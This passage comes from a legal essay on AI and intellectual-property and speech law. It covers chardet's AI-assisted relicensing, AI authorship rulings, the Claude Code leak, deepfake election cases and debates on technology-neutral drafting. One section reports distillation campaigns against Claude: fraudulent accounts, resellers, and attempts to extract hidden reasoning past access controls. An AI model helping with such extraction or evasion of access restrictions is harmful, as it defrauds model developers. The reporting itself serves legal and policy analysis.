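An American court would ask whether version 7 contains protected expression from the earlier versions. Exposure to the old code shows only that copying was possible. The LGPL allows people to copy and read the code privately, because its conditions apply when they distribute it. Nobody disputes the exposure, so Pilgrim's claim depends on similarity.

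A low JPlag score does not settle whether rewritten code derives from the original. Corbet points out that if an AI had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a checker would find little similarity, yet most people would agree that the translation was derived from chardet. Pilgrim's chardet is itself an example, since he translated Mozilla's detector and inherited its license.

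Many American courts use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) to find copying that goes beyond a program's literal text. They break the program down into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines. They then filter out whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates, and compare what is left. Blanchard argues that the new chardet shares nothing protected with the old one. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that either give an answer or narrow the candidates. He also says that Firefox and Google have independently written detectors that use similar techniques, which suggests that the problem dictates them.

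Blanchard is not a neutral judge of this, but people with less at stake agree with him. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7 to carry that license, because nobody had identified any protected material that survived in it. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open-source licensing, reached the same view in *The Chardet Controversy*. But The Build's *You never actually own a project* argues that Pilgrim is right and that nothing Blanchard did with Claude gave him the right to relicense the code.

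Pilgrim could still argue that Claude learned chardet's structure in training and reproduced it, but he would have to show that the new code is similar to the old. He could also sue Anthropic over the training itself, but winning would not put version 7 under the LGPL. Blanchard relies on *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit treated copying during development as fair use because the finished product contained none of Sony's code. But human engineers wrote Connectix's product, and no court has ruled on a rewrite by an AI model trained on the original. Pilgrim does not appear to have sued.

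Some of the anger was about the name. Corbet thinks a new library called "detectchar" would have drawn far fewer objections. Blanchard kept the name so that millions of users would get the faster version without switching. Meeker treats this as a trademark question and suspects that Blanchard may effectively control the name after maintaining the library for so many years.

The uncertainty affects developers even without a lawsuit. A packager for Fedora, a version of Linux, asked the project's legal list for advice and noted that he could stay on version 6 for quite a while. Corbet warns that if telling a model to rewrite code is enough to remove a copyleft license, the same method threatens every kind of software license. Meeker already considers copyleft "moribund," but she doubts that many people will rewrite a project only to escape it, because they would have to maintain their own version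 and persuade others to trust it. Her argument is stronger for large projects than for small libraries, where an AI model can also do much of the maintenance.

### Works that no human wrote

Blanchard later replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which does not even require users to keep a notice. He did this to avoid the question of whether anyone owns code that Claude wrote. A license condition can be enforced under copyright law only if someone holds the copyright.

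Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the human-authorship rule with a picture generated by his software, the "Creativity Machine." He applied to register it with the machine as sole author and himself as owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The Copyright Act does not define "author," so the court looked at how the Act uses the word. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. These provisions do not fit a machine, which has no lifespan, family or intentions. The trial judge had also rejected Thaler's claim to own the picture as the machine's employer, because there was no copyright for an employer to take over.

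On March 2, 2026, the day Blanchard released his rewrite, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The lower court's ruling did not decide whether a person who uses a machine can be the author of its output, because Thaler had raised that argument too late.

Jason Allen is testing in a Colorado court whether copyright covers a picture he made with Midjourney, an image generator, using more than 600 prompts. He compares the software to a camera. The Copyright Office replies that the law protects only the expression a human contributes, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The court had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared.

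If the Office is right, the rule matters much more for copyleft licenses than for permissive ones. Someone who gives code away with no conditions loses almost nothing if it turns out to have no owner. A developer who wants to keep AI-written code open needs a copyright to enforce the license, and may have one only in the parts that people wrote or arranged.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic soon faced the same problem with its own code. On March 30, 2026, it published an update to Claude Code, the coding agent that Blanchard had used. The update accidentally included a source map, a file that turns the scrambled public version back into readable code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found it and posted more than 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

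Anthropic sent DMCA notices, and GitHub blocked about 8,100 repositories, or project folders. Anthropic quickly narrowed its claims to just under a hundred, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. The notices suited exact copies, but a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, very quickly published Claw-Code, a Python rewrite of the core program made with OpenAI's Codex. It became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, and its makers maintain that it contains none of Anthropic's files.

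Jin's description of the claw-code project calls it a "clean-room Python rewrite." But Jin also describes one continuous session that began with "reading the original harness structure" and ended with working code, so the reading and writing were not kept separate, as they would be in a clean room. (The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools and manages its work.) The stated aim was to capture the program's "architectural patterns." Anthropic therefore has a stronger argument than Pilgrim that its program's structure was copied, although a court applying the *Altai* test might filter out many of those patterns as ideas.

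Anthropic would also have to show what it owns. Heise online describes Claude Code as AI-generated. Anthropic would have to register the code before suing, and the Copyright Office asks applicants to exclude AI-generated material that is more than trivial. A defendant would ask which of the 512,000 lines a person wrote. Anthropic could claim those lines, and perhaps the way its engineers selected and arranged the rest. It does not appear to have sued over Claw-Code, so no court has had to separate the human-written parts of a large program from the AI-generated ones. Trade secret law offers little help against people who read the code after Anthropic published it, even though it did so by mistake.

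### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can also copy what a model does without seeing any of its code. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a rival distills those models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at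 once.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to harvest answers.

Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, not copyright infringement. Claude's answers probably aren't protected by copyright, and developers' terms usually give customers whatever rights exist. Even if Anthropic owned a copyright in the answers, it would have to argue that training on others' text without permission is unlawful, while defending its own training on books and web pages as fair use.

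A claim under the terms of service does not depend on who wrote the output, but the terms bind only someone who agreed to them. A Chinese laboratory that buys access from a reseller may deny having agreed, and an American judgment is hard to collect in China. Copyright law can also block a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts, partly because X was trying to control copying of material it did not own. A developer suing over machine-written answers could meet the same objection.

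Trade secret law protects information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's parameters qualify, but distillation doesn't obtain them, and the model's answers are not secret because the company sells them. The law also permits reverse engineering, which fairly describes studying a product through its answers. Anthropic's best claim probably concerns Claude's hidden reasoning, which it says Moonshot tried to reconstruct. Using false accounts to get that reasoning may count as misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Computer-fraud law might apply to a company that opens new accounts after Anthropic has closed its old ones. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) considers the hacking and trade secret statutes likely insufficient against extraction on this scale. No court appears to have decided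 a distillation case on any of these theories.

### Bills against distillation

The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill from April, would apply regardless of who owns a model's answers. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms that specifically forbid training another model this way. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets. Officials would also consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations.

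The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on April 22 (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*), and the next day the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Senators introduced a similar bill in August, and in October members of both parties proposed one that would have the federal standards agency write guidance on these attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). No new law had passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the House bill. The government had also not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has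 meanwhile changed its product, for example by stopping customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped to extract Claude's reasoning.

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition relies too heavily on terms of service. A company could widen the definition by rewriting its own terms, without a vote in Congress. The bill also targets only foreign companies. An American startup that trained a model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, would not face the bill's sanctions, and Anthropic would have only the older laws to use against it.

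## Arguments for stretching old laws and for writing new ones

The House bill on distillation is based on the belief that contract, copyright and hacking law cannot adequately control it. Lawyers have argued since the early days of the web about whether existing laws can handle new technology, usually starting with a talk by Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago.

### The law of the horse

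In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a conference talk on property in cyberspace, Easterbrook (1996) argued that lawyers should develop sound general rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks. He recalled that a former dean of his law school was proud that it offered no course in "the law of the horse." Plenty of cases concern people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student who read only those would learn little about contracts or injuries and would understand even horse cases badly. Easterbrook thought that studying the law of computer networks on its own would have the same result.

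He said that whatever he knew about cyberspace would be outdated in five years and that his predictions were worthless. He trusted legislators no more than himself, because "error in legislation is common" and interest groups push for favors. The law had not even settled the question of when a researcher may photocopy a journal article. His advice was mostly to do nothing: "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements."

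People who cite Easterbrook's talk as an argument against new laws tend to leave out that he also wanted clearer rules, and new property rights where none existed, so that people would have something to bargain over. His example was internet addresses. Somebody had registered clinton96.org and used it to mock the president's reelection campaign, and Easterbrook thought the law should not tolerate that kind of appropriation. When in doubt, he would give the right to the author, because an author can always waive a right but has great difficulty getting one by contract. The voice actors who sued Lovo could make the same argument for a right in their voices.

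Bargaining is a poor way to deal with undressing apps, though, because the woman in the picture isn't seeking payment and usually doesn't know the man who made it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) updates the argument, finding the same pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT and deepfakes, in which wonder turns to fear and fear leads to legislation. It argues that the resulting laws protect established companies and replace long-standing principles with brittle rules, although the general tools of the common law (law that judges develop case by case) already work. The *Midler* ruling is a fair example of such a tool working, though it protects only famous voices.

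Legislators who accept that they can't foresee new machines often try to write "technology-neutral" laws, which describe conduct or results rather than naming a device. Bennett Moses (2007) writes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that people expect such laws to treat competing technologies alike and not to go out of date. Congress designed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape, and it went out of date when people began to copy music over the internet, for which it gave owners nothing. The robocall law, passed a year earlier, names no particular machine and has aged much better.

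In the United States, a law that applies regardless of what the speaker says is also much easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law about one kind of message. The robocall ban, for example, applies both to calls that imitate a president's voice and to calls advertising carpet cleaning.

### When difficulty did the law's work

Easterbrook conceded that computers made copying cheaper. He said that might call for more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum" was no reason to change the substance of the law. Much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

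Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says Judge Frank Easterbrook was wrong to dismiss internet law as a subject. In *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2021), she borrows an idea from the scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, who argued that every legal principle comes with a picture of the situation it is for. She adds that this picture includes whatever makes an act difficult. Before about 1890, someone who wanted to spread an embarrassing image of a neighbor had to draw it, and there was no gossip press to buy it, so society could manage without a law of privacy. After quick photography and scandal sheets arrived, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for a new legal right to restore the protection that those difficulties had provided.

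Drones upset a later balance in the same way. A person can glare at a photographer or build a fence, but neither works against a flying camera. Kaminski cites her colleague Harry Surden, who calls such obstacles "latent structural constraints" and thinks legislators should sometimes create a legal right to replace one that is lost.

Easterbrook's rule works well when AI makes an already illegal act easier. If AI helps criminals break into more computers, the existing offense still applies and the police need more staff. The rule works badly when an act was legal only because it was hard to do. Congress left sound-alike recordings legal when only a gifted mimic could make them, so hiring more prosecutors would not stop people from making them with AI.

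Kaminski cautions that a changed scene starts an argument but doesn't settle it, and that the approach can be nostalgic because it tends to assume the old balance was a good one. An opponent can ask why this technology deserves a law when earlier ones got none. People were pasting faces onto nude bodies long before image generators, and for years most legislatures did nothing. The reply has to be that the number of victims changed, as it plainly did with undressing apps.

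Kaminski (2017) argues in *Authorship, Disrupted* that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only where the law has made that feature matter, which explains many of the failures of borrowed laws. For example, the lack of a photographer defeats a copyright claim but makes no difference under Britain's pseudo-photograph rule.

### Limits of neutral drafting

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds. People may want a special law to restrict or encourage the technology. They may be unsure how existing rules apply to it. An existing rule may cover too much or too little. A rule may also rest on a premise that is no longer true, as the 2003 child pornography law does, because Congress expected wholly artificial images to stay too expensive to make.

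She agrees with Easterbrook that most new things need no new law, and retells a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. Courts have often applied old laws well to new technology. When businesses moved their records onto computers, many judges adjusted the old rule of evidence that required an original entry. But she also describes Illinois cases about animals injured by trains. The state's supreme court first treated a railway line as a public highway and later as private property, and the railroad won both times.

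Better drafting would not remove the difficulty. Suppose a law requires every car to have a particular kind of anti-lock brake. A legislator can make it technology-neutral by requiring any car to stop within a certain distance. But Bennett Moses imagines a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, which the neutral law would needlessly ban. The drafter can keep moving to a more general goal, but would end up with a rule like "All must act so as to preserve human life," which no manufacturer could follow. Bennett Moses concludes that neutrality has to come from a whole legal system, in which agencies, courts and law reform bodies keep adjusting the rules. The FCC's ruling on AI voices is close to what she describes.

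In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg points out that American copyright law has relied on technology-neutral default rules for four decades, yet Congress has revised it many times and it still treats equivalent technologies differently. He would instead write laws for known technologies, with some flexibility within each field, and let courts and agencies decide whether those laws cover a new invention.

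There has been a similar argument about surveillance law. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), the drafters of the 1986 electronic communications statute meant it to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are now decades out of date. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, would make the rules more neutral between technologies, for example by giving email the procedural protections the Wiretap Act gives phone calls.

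In a 2010 symposium issue of the Texas Law Review, *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, law professor Paul Ohm took the opposite side and argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws. A statute tied to one technology loses its force as people abandon that technology, he argued, so investigators who want the same power over its successor have to go back to Congress and justify it. Under a neutral statute, they get the new power without a debate.

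Ohm's argument is persuasive for police powers, because a lapse in the law harms the government, which can easily ask for a new one. It applies poorly to intimate images, because a lapse there harms the victims, who waited more than a decade for Congress to replace the DMCA notice with something better.

### What a borrowed charge hides

Richman and Stuntz raise a different objection, which applies even when the old law works perfectly. They worry about what the public learns from cases like Capone's. Voters learn from a murder conviction that a murder happened and that the police solved it, but they learn very little from a tax conviction. Would-be criminals learn the wrong lesson, which in Capone's case, as Richman and Stuntz put it, was to stay out of the newspapers and at least pretend to pay taxes. Lawyers usually discuss such cases as a question of fairness to the defendant, and courts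 usually answer that a defendant has no right to escape a small charge because he has committed larger crimes. Richman and Stuntz mostly accept that answer.

The case against Hunter Moore had the same defect. People could learn from his conviction only that he should not have paid a hacker.

Richman and Stuntz wrote in 2005, when federal prosecutors were charging suspected terrorists with immigration offenses and similar crimes. The Justice Department then had trouble claiming success because it had never proved in court that these people were terrorists. Richman and Stuntz still accepted the practice where prosecutors have no realistic alternative. Their argument mainly supports having an offense that accurately describes the wrongdoing, even if most of the prison time comes from another charge. James Strahler's forgery charge could add little to his sentence, but it put on record that posting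 the fakes was itself a crime.

### Election deepfakes in court

In September 2024, California adopted new laws on election deepfakes, while the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, decided that an existing law applied to them.

California enacted two laws on deceptive election content after Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire online, published a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice says she is a "diversity hire." Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. One law let people sue anyone who maliciously spread deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and required a label on satire. The other made large platforms remove or label such content. Kohls, X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee all sued.

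In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. He found that the law on speakers violated the First Amendment because it singled out political speech by its content and the state could have used less restrictive means, such as answering a false video with a true one. The label that law required would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

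When Mendez first blocked the second law, in October 2024, he also observed that people harmed by altered depictions could already seek remedies under defamation, privacy and copyright law. This is Easterbrook's argument applied to a deepfake, and it is only partly right. Harris could hardly have won a libel case over an obvious joke, and the copyright in news footage of her belongs to whoever filmed it. Perhaps the law should offer no remedy for an obvious joke. But if someone made a convincing fake of a candidate from another person's footage and released it the night before a vote, the candidate would have little recourse beyond a libel suit that would end long after the election.

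Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share realistic deepfakes close to an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She held that Kohls had no standing, because nobody would mistake his labeled parodies for real, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal. The law stayed in force, but neither court decided whether it is constitutional. X brought its own challenge in April 2025, relying on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

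Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC for a regulation on deceptive AI in campaign advertising. The commission declined to write one and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a person uses. This created no new restriction on speech for a court to weigh.

That choice leaves the rule narrow. The main part of the ban covers only candidates and people working for them, and it forbids them to pose as speaking for an opponent in a damaging way. It would not apply to Kohls, and probably not to Steve Kramer, who said he had ordered the fake Biden calls on his own initiative. A campaign that faked a rival's words but named itself as the sponsor could argue that it had not posed as anyone. Enforcement also requires four commissioners' votes, and the FEC lost its quorum in spring 2025.

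### Tests that both sides use

Advocates of old and new laws tend to ask the same practical questions about them, including questions about speed. Extending an old law has a reputation for being quick, and the FCC did it with a ruling in under three months, but the FEC took more than a year to say that its old ban covered new technology. To a victim, how fast a law works after it takes effect matters at least as much. For example, X removed pictures within about a day under a 1998 statute.

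It is harder to write a law that fits the harm without exposing it to constitutional challenge. A law fits well when the fact to be proved is close to the injury, as in the Danish bill, where the questions are whether the imitation is realistic and whether the person agreed to it. But when the injury comes from what a video shows or says, a law that fits closely has to describe content, and in the United States such a law is likely to face the strictest constitutional test. California's law on speakers lost partly because it described its target precisely. European legislators have more freedom to write laws of this kind.

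Laws also differ in whom they bind. Computer-fraud law applies to someone who steals a photograph but not to those who repost it. A state that tries to bind platforms runs into Section 230, as California did, whereas Congress can override that earlier federal statute by writing a new duty. This supports new federal law, and it has no bearing on whether states should write new laws against users.

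A victim may need both a law that gets material removed and one that punishes the person responsible. Copies of a picture can stay on other websites after the person who posted it goes to prison, and if the picture is only taken down, that person is free to start again. Minnesota's ban on undressing tools is meant to prevent such pictures from being made.

Old laws can overreach too, though critics usually make this objection to new ones. The government's reading of computer-fraud law in *Van Buren* would have covered an employee who sent personal email from a work computer. Overreach may be easier to correct in an old law, because a court can reject one reading and leave the rest of the statute alone. A judge who finds a new speech law too broad may strike down all of it, and the legislature then has to start over.

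The clearest advantage of extending old laws over writing new ones seems to be that old laws are more likely to survive in court, but an agency's reading of an old law has been less secure since *McLaughlin*. A person who sues over an AI-voiced call may have to persuade each new judge that the FCC was right to read the old law as covering such calls.
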